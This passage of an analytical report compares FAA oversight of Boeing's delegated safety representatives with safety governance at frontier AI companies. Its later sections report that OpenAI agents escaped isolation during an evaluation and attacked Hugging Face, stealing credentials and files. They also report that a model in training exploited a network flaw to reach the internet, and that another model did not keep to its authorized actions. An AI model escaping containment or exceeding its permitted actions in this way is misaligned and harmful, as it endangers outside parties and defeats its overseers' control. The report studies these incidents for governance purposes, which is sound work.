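The FAA took 20 months to issue instructions on the interference ban and on representatives' contact with its staff. It published them on 7 September 2022 in *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members (UM)* (2022), an eight-page supplement to the old ODA order. In July 2024 the FAA (2024) invited comments on a full revision of the order that would cover both subjects and the approval of new representatives.

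The final version, FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), is dated 1 October 2025, nearly five years after the Act. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, it also provides for the advisers. The Act set no deadline for this order, and the law applied to companies even before the order was issued. But the FAA's staff and the companies work from the order, so a right Congress granted in 2020 could easily have remained unfamiliar to the people it was meant for.

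The draft also introduced a "systems based approach to oversight". Whistleblowers had complained to the Senate Commerce Committee about this kind of change. Under this approach, the advisers can still pay closer attention to individual representatives if they have the time.

Congress made modest changes in the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2024), which became law that May. It added ethics training for company employees who do certification work for the FAA, and a forum every two years where companies share good practice, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization* (2024) describes. It also extended the funding for approving representatives to 2028, and until then the FAA must brief Congress on the approvals twice a year instead of every 90 days. None of this changed who employs the representatives. The ban on interference was still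 in force in August 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*.

### The alternatives Congress did not adopt

Congress could have returned the work to FAA staff, who are not paid by Boeing. In their 2017 dissent, three FAA unions had raised the problem of Boeing's financial interest. However, they opposed a further cut in the FAA's role and did not ask for an end to delegation.

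The obvious objection to replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives with FAA engineers is cost. If the representatives spent a fifth of their time on FAA work, the agency would need 300 full-time engineers to replace them, more than 12 times as many as its Boeing office had. The Special Committee had also defended delegation by citing expertise and delegation's safety record.

The argument from expertise is weaker than it looks, because engineers gain expertise by doing the work, and the FAA's engineers had been doing less of it. Still, the agency could not have built that expertise quickly. Having FAA employees make the decisions would not have guaranteed good ones either. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the 787's lightning protection and the MAX's rudder cable, and FAA staff were still reviewing the MCAS safety analysis months after the redesign.

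A cheaper alternative was for the FAA to go back to appointing representatives and dealing with them directly. The argument for this was that designated engineering representatives (DERs) had their livelihoods at stake. Congress adopted parts of that system, including FAA approval of representatives and a regular FAA contact for them, but left the company in charge of them. It also asked a separate panel to study whether other features of the FAA's designee programs were worth copying.

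The FAA has since moved further away from individual appointments. NATA, a trade group for aviation businesses, reports in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) that the agency's 2025 order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favor of ODAs because "managing organizations is more efficient". This probably does reduce the FAA's workload, but some of the time saved is time its engineers once spent talking to the people who made the findings. Direct appointment would not have removed the conflict of interest, though, since many DERs also worked for the manufacturer.

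Congress could also have left the representatives at Boeing and made them report to someone independent of the airplane programs. Boeing had suggested considering this in its slides after the 2016 survey. The change would have cost far less than hiring hundreds of FAA engineers, and would have protected representatives from the managers with the most to gain from an approval. The Act allows a company to organize its unit this way but does not require it.

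## Has the pressure stopped since the reforms?

Boeing's authorized representatives have continued to report pressure since Congress changed the rules in December 2020. They appear to report it less often than before, but the most encouraging figures come from a survey that Boeing commissioned. Fear of retaliation has also fallen more slowly than reports of interference. In the latest case known to have drawn an FAA penalty, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX that the representative had already judged noncompliant.

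### The FAA's interviews of 2021

From May to July 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing employees about the ODA unit, according to Stars and Stripes. Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35 percent, or about 11 people, raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. One employee described a culture in which representatives were "supposed to be a rubber stamp". Another said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing".

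Ian Won, the acting head of the FAA's Boeing office, sent the company these results in a letter dated 19 August 2021. He wrote that Boeing's culture seemed to make it harder for representatives to communicate openly with the FAA. He also wrote that the company's structure gave it "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". He planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people in the unit.

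Boeing replied that it took the matter "with the utmost seriousness", had referred the results for internal review, and had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence. It supported the plan for a wider survey.

The 35 percent is a rough figure. The FAA spoke to about 2 percent of the unit's members, and Levin noted it was unclear how well they represented the rest. Even if the agency had picked them at random, the true share could have been from about a fifth to a half.

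The interviews also came too early to test the reforms, because the FAA had not yet begun approving new representatives or issued its instructions on interference. By 2021, however, the FAA's response had changed. After its interviews in the winter of 2016–17, the agency had been satisfied with how Boeing handled pressure. This time it heard from fewer people but told Boeing in writing that the company had a problem.

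### Boeing's surveys of 2019 and 2022

The next survey came from Boeing. In May 2022 the company had Integrity Lab, a firm that studies corporate culture, send 26 questions to the unit's members. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* compared the results with those of a survey that Boeing had run itself in 2019:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Boeing | Integrity Lab, for Boeing |
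| People surveyed | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Response rate | 60% | 71% |
| Had encountered or perceived interference | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Had some concern about retaliation for reporting it | 37.1% | 24.1% |

On these figures, the number of people reporting interference fell from about 240 to about 100. Both response rates were high. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard Business School professor who founded Integrity Lab, said such surveys typically get replies from 30 to 40 percent.

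Some of the drop may come from the change in survey method. The FAA helped write the 2022 questions, which differed from those asked in 2019. The move to an outside firm probably increased reports of interference, since people may be franker with a stranger than with their employer. Boeing released only a summary, so it is hard to tell how much the wording mattered. But when respondents were asked directly about the trend, 49.4 percent thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and 5.6 percent thought it was getting worse.

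Fear of retaliation fell more slowly. In 2022 it was only about five points below the 29 percent in Boeing's 2016 survey, and more people were worried about reporting interference than had encountered any. A company can train its managers to behave better within a year or two, but employees may need much longer to believe that a complaint won't hurt them.

Tom Galantowicz, who led the ODA unit for Boeing, said that the results showed "some progress" and that there was more to do. He also said that the FAA had assigned each representative a contact from its own staff, as the 2020 Act required. In June 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years instead of the usual five. Won told the company that he wanted improvements, including better protection for representatives whose concerns threatened a schedule or a budget.

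### What the expert panel found

The outside panel Congress had ordered first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also interviewed people at Boeing and the FAA, holding over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

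This is the broadest study of the unit since the crashes, but the panel rarely says how many interviewees made a given complaint. Its findings are therefore better evidence of how pressure could still reach a representative than of how often it did. Nondisclosure agreements kept the panel from publishing Boeing's proprietary material. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

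In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of the ODA unit from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it added an ombudsperson whom representatives could consult. The panel concluded that the new structure reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", particularly through salaries and furlough ranking, which affects whom Boeing sends home first when it cuts staff.

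Part of the change existed only "on paper". Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in Boeing's annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

Some representatives told the FAA panel that their leaders' behavior changed after they raised concerns about interference, and some said they received new assignments they had not asked for. It would be hard to prove that this was retaliation, because a manager can have good reasons for reassigning an engineer, and an engineer who has just complained may see punishment where there is none. But a manager who did want to punish an engineer would probably choose a method that is hard to prove.

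The panel also found that managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could be asked to investigate safety reports, sometimes from within their own chain of command, and that some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Boeing had set up a confidential portal called Speak Up in 2019, but interviewees doubted that it was anonymous. They preferred to tell their managers, and the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically.

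Protection against interference also caused problems. The panel heard that some representatives and other engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with one another, and that people sometimes mistook a heated technical argument for interference. Engineers need to have such arguments, and a representative may learn less about the design if they avoid them for fear of a complaint.

When the panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its protections worked, the company produced none. The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring their effect. It also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the company's annual incentive award for 2022, so executives had little direct financial reason to check whether the protections worked.

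FAA staff said that in some cases FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the representative, without consulting either. The panel did not date these cases, and some may be older than the reforms. If they are recent, the FAA could still grant an approval that a representative had refused.

### Two engineers and their performance reviews

Two months after the panel's report, the union for Boeing's engineers, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), publicized a case in which managers allegedly used performance reviews to punish representatives. According to SPEEA (2024), two engineers with ODA duties insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo an analysis of the onboard computer networks on the 777 and 787, using different assumptions, to comply with new FAA guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and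 delay production. The argument lasted nearly six months. The FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing redid the work.

Both engineers received identical negative evaluations at their next performance reviews, which Boeing uses to decide on raises, promotions and layoffs. The union says the engineers' manager admitted to rating them poorly at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had lost the argument, and that Boeing still refused to change the reviews. One engineer left the company. The other filed a complaint through Speak Up.

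Boeing reported the complaint to the FAA, as the rules required. It then told the engineer that the complaint met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation, and closed the case. The union asked to see Boeing's report to the FAA, and Boeing refused. On 18 April 2024 SPEEA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board to obtain the report. The remaining engineer's appeal against the review was still open then.

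This account comes from the union, which is a party to the dispute. The manager's alleged admission would be strong evidence, but the union is the only source for it. Boeing's answer may also be legally correct. Congress defined one kind of interference as conduct meant to influence a representative's work, and a bad review given after the work is finished cannot change that work. It can still affect the representative's next decision and those of colleagues who hear about it.

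If the union's account is right, the reforms partly worked. The engineers held to their position, the FAA supported them, and the company corrected the analysis. But Boeing still controlled the engineers' careers and allegedly punished them for prevailing.

### The attempt to return authority in 2023

Boeing's representatives used to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished airliner needs before delivery. The FAA took the job back for the 737 MAX on 26 November 2019, while the airplane was grounded, and for the 787 on 15 February 2022, after repeated production defects. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority.

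The FAA's stated conditions for returning the job to Boeing concerned the quality of the airplanes. In 2019 it wanted Boeing to have "fully functional quality control and verification processes" (quoted in View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*). For the 787, the agency would wait until it was confident that Boeing's processes consistently produced airplanes that met its design standards (Shepardson and Johnson 2022). In a later letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA promised to first ensure that Boeing's production system was "stable".

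In August 2023, during an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), FAA officials asked to return the certificates for both airplanes. When the auditors asked what criteria the officials had used, the FAA said that criteria existed but could not produce them. It referred instead to Boeing's own approach to showing that production was stable and eliminating undue pressure (DOT OIG, *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024).

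The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's airplanes had steadily improved. The auditors tested this with the official's own data on 737 inspections. From December 2020 to July 2023, the average number of issues per inspection rose by about 0.09 a month, or nearly three in total. Inspectors may have become stricter, so the rise does not prove that the airplanes got worse, but it hardly supports the claim. For the 787, the FAA had the results of only three inspections.

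The officials also did not know that colleagues elsewhere in the FAA were still investigating complaints of undue pressure at Boeing. Those complaints were relevant because FAA managers told the auditors that representatives were most likely to face pressure at this final inspection, the last step before Boeing can deliver an airplane. When representatives did the inspections, Boeing could present an airplane at any time and expect a quick answer. The FAA had reduced this pressure on its own inspectors by requiring Boeing to schedule each inspection.

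Managers who favored returning the certificates argued that Boeing had made changes to protect its representatives, and that nobody could tell whether the changes worked until the representatives were doing these inspections again. This is a good argument for a trial, provided the FAA decides beforehand what result would count as failure.

On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but Boeing had delivered the airplane two months earlier without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The FAA continued to issue the airworthiness certificates itself.

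The auditors recommended that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria" for returning authority, with input from the team that oversees Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025.

### Thirty-four complaints of pressure

DOT OIG also examined how the FAA dealt with 34 allegations, reported by Boeing, that someone at the company had put undue pressure on a representative. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

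Boeing and the FAA both contributed to the delay. Before June 2023, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After it updated its procedures manual that month, it did so within seven days, but it still left out details the FAA needed, and the agency had to write and ask for them. In September 2023 the FAA added another layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which extended its own time limit from 30 days to 75.

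The number 34 is a poor measure of how common pressure was. The auditors did not find that all of the allegations were true, and roughly 100 people in the 2022 survey said they had encountered or perceived interference. People may also report more often when they trust the system more. The delays are easier to interpret. A representative who complained could wait more than a year, while still working for Boeing, for the FAA to decide whether the company had handled the complaint properly.

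### The penalties of 2025

On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations, mostly in production, between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency had identified hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at the factory in Wichita, Kansas, where Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselages. Boeing had also sought airworthiness certificates for two airplanes that were not airworthy.

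One allegation was that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit pressured a representative in the unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had determined that the airplane did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA did not say whether the representative gave in.

The FAA's own staff were already issuing the certificates for every new MAX, so the representative was presumably being pressed to sign something else that Boeing needed before delivery. So the FAA had not ended the pressure at earlier steps by taking back the final one.

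The FAA announced penalties only against Boeing and did not say whether the employee was a supervisor. If the employee was a supervisor, the agency could have imposed the personal fines that Congress introduced in 2020, the provision most likely to worry an individual manager.

Boeing paid the US$3.1 million fine in full in January 2026. Neither Boeing nor the FAA announced the payment, and it became public only on 2 September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the Alaska Airlines accident, said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. The FAA replied by repeating that it had imposed the maximum the law allowed, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por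 fallas de seguridad* (2026). Both were probably right, and if so, Congress would have to change the law.

### The return of the certificates

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2025, again for three years. On 26 September, two weeks after it proposed the fines, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes from 29 September, alternating weeks with the FAA. The agency said it had thoroughly reviewed Boeing's production quality and the change would free its inspectors to watch more of the assembly work. The arrangement began one day before the deadline for the measurable criteria that the auditors had recommended. The FAA mentioned no such criteria in its announcement.

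On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing the certificates for all airplanes of both types, effective 20 July. The agency explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did.

Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) called the FAA's growing trust crucial to Boeing's plans to build and deliver more airplanes. The article, from Bloomberg, also traced Boeing's loss of authority to the door plug accident, but the FAA had taken back the authority to issue certificates for both types before then. As production rises, Boeing's representatives will make the final inspections under a busier delivery schedule than the FAA's inspectors had.

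### What "comparable" findings measure

The FAA did not define "production quality findings" in its release. The phrase most likely means defects inspectors recorded on finished airplanes. If so, Boeing's representatives found about as many problems in their weeks as the FAA's inspectors did in theirs.

This has some bearing on pressure, because Boeing's weeks should have produced fewer findings if managers had routinely persuaded representatives to overlook defects. The comparison was also much better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, since both groups inspected the same types of airplanes over the same months.

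But an average is a poor way to detect rare events, and pressure on a final inspection may matter only a few times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that Boeing certified 150 airplanes in its weeks and that honest inspections would have found five problems on each. If managers got a representative to drop one serious finding on each of three airplanes, the average would fall from 5 to 4.98. That difference would be too small to notice, but three unsafe airplanes might have been delivered.

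The trial's conditions were also unusual. Everyone knew which weeks were Boeing's and which were the FAA's, and Boeing knew that good results could win back its authority. A manager tempted to pressure a representative had good reason to wait until the trial was over. At first the trial covered only "some" airplanes, and the FAA did not say how it chose them.

Pressure that fails would not appear in the data. In SPEEA's account, the two engineers resisted their managers and Boeing corrected its work, so a quality check would have recorded a success. The harm was to the engineers' careers, and perhaps to others' willingness to resist.

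Representatives do more than issue airworthiness certificates, and issuing one does not reopen the approved design. Even a perfect inspection of the finished aircraft would not have caught MCAS's reliance on one sensor. The comparison in 2025 and 2026 provides no evidence about representatives who judge designs, and Boeing kept that delegated authority throughout.

The FAA still had good reasons to return the certificates. Its own staff had been certifying every new MAX for four years when the Alaska Airlines airplane left the factory without its bolts, so an independent inspection at the end of the line did not guarantee safety. Missing bolts are easier to spot while mechanics are still closing the panel. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said that inspectors could now concentrate on finding risks earlier in production. That is probably a better use of their time, but catching more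 defects would not show that representatives are free to refuse.

To find out whether the pressure has stopped, the FAA could repeat the same anonymous survey every year, publish how many complaints of pressure it receives and how long it takes to resolve them, and compare the pay and promotions of representatives who have refused approvals with those of their colleagues. The FAA has said that its inspectors will observe whether Boeing's employees can report safety issues without fear of retribution, but it has not said how they will measure this.

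The Inspector General is also examining the FAA's oversight again, in a new audit that will cover Boeing, other aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

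## How does the position of safety officers in AI companies compare?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each largely decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release. Their staff test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. Here, *AI safety officer* means a person or committee inside the company assigned to judge the results. Most of these people, like Boeing's authorized representatives, work for the company that wants the approval.

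### Who decides at each company

Anthropic gives the job of safety officer to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out the procedure. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections in place, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may go on to develop or release.

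The officer therefore shares the decision with the person who runs the company, rather than just advising. But the policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, or what happens if the two disagree. An officer who refuses would be opposing the head of their own company, which is similar to the position many Boeing engineers were in.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors, normally receive the report after the decision. Both must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic can use the reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

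Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Under the original framework, the chief executive appointed the advisers for one-year terms and could override them, but the board could overrule the chief executive, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

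OpenAI's safety committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit that still oversees the company. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of the restructuring, has examined. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.

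Google has published less about who decides whether to release a model. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows an "appropriate governance function" to accept the risk of a limited release to trusted testers. A GovAI researcher complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the document doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's employees may well know, but outsiders can't check whether the company followed its own procedure.

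### Six points of comparison

The table describes authorized representatives as they have worked since Congress passed its reforms in 2020.

| | Authorized representative at Boeing | Safety officers at the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | Boeing selects and pays them; the FAA must approve new ones | The companies choose and pay their own staff; OpenAI's committee consists of directors |
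| Power to block | Can withhold a finding, though Boeing can appeal to the FAA | Anthropic: shared with the chief executive. OpenAI: the advisers recommend, and the committee can halt a release. Google: a forum approves releases |
| Direct line to an outside authority | An FAA adviser, whom they may contact freely | No assigned contact at a regulator; Anthropic uses outside reviewers in some cases |
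| Duty to disclose | Falls on Boeing, which must give the FAA safety critical information | Falls on the company, under its own policies and some state and EU rules |
| Standard applied | Federal safety rules | Mostly thresholds that the company wrote |
| Penalties for interference | Fines, including personal ones for supervisors | Mostly the company's promise not to retaliate, with some legal protection for whistleblowers |

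How the power to block compares depends on which role at an AI company is matched with Boeing's authorized representative. A representative judged one design item at a time, often with the test data at hand, so the closest match is probably the specialist who tests a model for a dangerous ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is more like Boeing's lead ODA administrator, a vice president who ran the unit and dealt with the FAA.

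Anthropic's specialists write the assessment, and more senior people decide what to do with it. An AI company can release a model despite a specialist's objection if its senior officers agree. A representative's refusal at Boeing had more force, because the company needed the representative's finding to get its certificate. Boeing could look for a more agreeable representative or appeal to the FAA, but it could not note the objection and deliver the airplane anyway.

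Anthropic gives safety specialists some protection. Employees can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and choose who receives the report. The options include an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is better than the arrangement an outside panel found at Boeing in 2024, where managers who set an engineer's pay could end up investigating that engineer's safety report. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

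But the channel is for "potential noncompliance with this policy". Boeing's reviewers dismissed a concern about MCAS because they found no real violation of a requirement, and an Anthropic employee could have a similar problem with a model that met every condition but still seemed dangerous. Anthropic does promise not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That promise is useful as a last resort, but few people would want to start by going public.

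### A standard the company can rewrite

Boeing argued with the FAA for three years over whether the MAX had to meet the latest rules, partly because of the effect on pilot training. The company could ask for an exception or lobby Congress for a different law, but it couldn't change the rule by itself. An AI company can usually change its safety policy with a board vote.

Anthropic did so in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out on its own, and a separate list of more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and that delay would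 last only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and a promise that would put a company out of business may not be worth much. But Boeing was also under competitive pressure, rushing to answer the Airbus A320neo, and the FAA's rules did not become easier to meet when it fell nine months behind.

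Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allow arguments based on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what other models already pose. Google DeepMind's framework gives the example of releasing a model when others are similarly capable and have few safeguards, so the added risk is probably low. This argument can be right, since withholding one of several similar models may protect nobody, but every company can make it by pointing at the others. An aircraft manufacturer can't justify a one-in-a-million chance of disaster by showing that a competitor's airplane is just as dangerous.

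Anthropic guards against misuse of the argument by requiring approval from its board and the Trust. The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself but does not need its consent.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and not all of the changes weakened it. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it revised its threshold for models that can automate AI research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold also determines when Anthropic must obtain an outside review, so changing it can delay the review or bring it forward. The explanation is believable, because nobody has much experience in measuring whether a model can automate AI research. Anthropic had already admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached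 an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgments than it would like.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty with its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, but on 1 September, with the update still unpublished, it announced that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore had to work out Astra's safeguards while preparing to release the model.

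OpenAI is developing *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In training guidelines of 29 September, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributed this to the unexpected complexity that appears at each new level of AI capability.

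A representative at Boeing who refused a design could cite a regulation and a number, such as one failure in 10 million flight hours. A safety specialist at an AI company who says that a model seems likely to deceive its users may have only a few test results to cite, and a manager in a hurry can easily dismiss the warning as an opinion.

### Where the comparison fails

The FAA delegated statutory authority to Boeing's representatives and could take it back, as it did with the airworthiness certificates. AI safety officers mostly exercise authority that comes from their employers. An agency can't take that authority back when the company misuses it, because no agency delegated it.

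The distinction is less sharp at OpenAI. The state attorneys general secured the committee's right to halt a release, and OpenAI can't remove it just by revising the Preparedness Framework. State law has also begun to give companies' own documents some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to have a safety framework, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties if it breaks this framework.

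But OpenAI still wrote the framework it has to follow. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. For instance, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. OpenAI describes the two documents as complementary and says its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. A company that faces penalties for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less in the enforceable document. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer framework, and the board's committee receives the important ones "for oversight".

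AI models can also harm outsiders before release, whereas a new airliner can kill a test crew but can't harm passengers until the manufacturer delivers it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked another company during a test. A safety officer whose authority begins at release would have had no say over that test. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that only its own staff use. Under Google DeepMind's framework, safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release and before high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

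AI companies also divide safety judgments among far fewer people than Boeing's ODA unit, where about 1,500 people each made narrow findings. At AI companies, a few senior people make a broad judgment about a whole model. They can consider how its abilities combine, which nobody did well for MCAS, but fewer people have an independent chance to refuse.

### Four tests in 2026

The attack in July was the most severe test. According to Not For Private Gain, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private files.

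In May, OpenAI employees noticed some of the agents communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack. The company did not learn that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

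The responders' advice resembles the reassurance that Boeing engineers gave one another about MCAS. In both cases, people with relevant knowledge looked at a warning, gave a plausible answer and went back to work. There is no sign that anyone threatened them. It is unclear whether anybody told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's members serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had assigned any staff to help oversee the company. Even the FAA's Boeing office, which had its own engineers, missed the danger of MCAS.

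OpenAI reacted much more strongly after the attack. For two weeks, it paused *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said that its tighter security had caused significant costs and delays. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level.

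That announcement is some evidence that the company's thresholds matter. OpenAI could have found reasons to place Astra just below the line, but it accepted stronger safeguards that Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety, admitted would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported her remarks and noted that the threshold had until then been theoretical. However, the company was also telling reporters how capable its next product was, so the label had some benefit for OpenAI too.

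On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. In June, OpenAI's responders had let an evaluation continue despite suspicious activity. The company stopped much more of its work in September over a smaller escape, probably because the attack between the two incidents had shown the danger.

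### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of one the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

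OpenAI gave up a release date for a flagship product while it was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Someone had run tests that could produce an unwelcome result, and the result reached people who acted on it. Boeing's managers seldom had to accept anything comparable from an authorized representative. A simulator result that Boeing's own engineers called "catastrophic" stayed in internal documents for years.

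But this case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's safety officers are independent. The company has not said publicly who made the decision. Its advisers may have insisted, the board's committee may have used its power, or executives may have decided on their own that they didn't want the model on the market. After the events of July and September, another escape could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. If executives already wanted to hold the model back, a safety officer who always agreed with them would have given the same answer as an independent one.

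Suppose an independent officer would have stopped this model nine times out of ten, and a compliant one eight times out of ten because management was also worried. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of officer equally likely should then, after learning that the model was stopped, put the chance that OpenAI's officer is independent at only about 53 percent. The stop would be much stronger evidence of independence if management had wanted to go ahead. If a compliant officer would then have stopped the model only one time in ten, the chance would be 90 percent.

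Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has provided somewhat better evidence, since it is at least clear that the committee made the requests he described. He testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that there had been no pushback. He didn't say how long the delays were or what they cost. The absence of pushback could mean either that OpenAI respects the committee or that the committee had not yet asked for anything that would hurt the company.

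How a company treats people who object also matters. Boeing's engineering union alleged that two representatives received bad performance reviews after winning a dispute over compliance. To judge an AI company, one would need to know whether the specialists who delayed a model still had their jobs, access and chances of promotion a year later.

### Checks from outside the company

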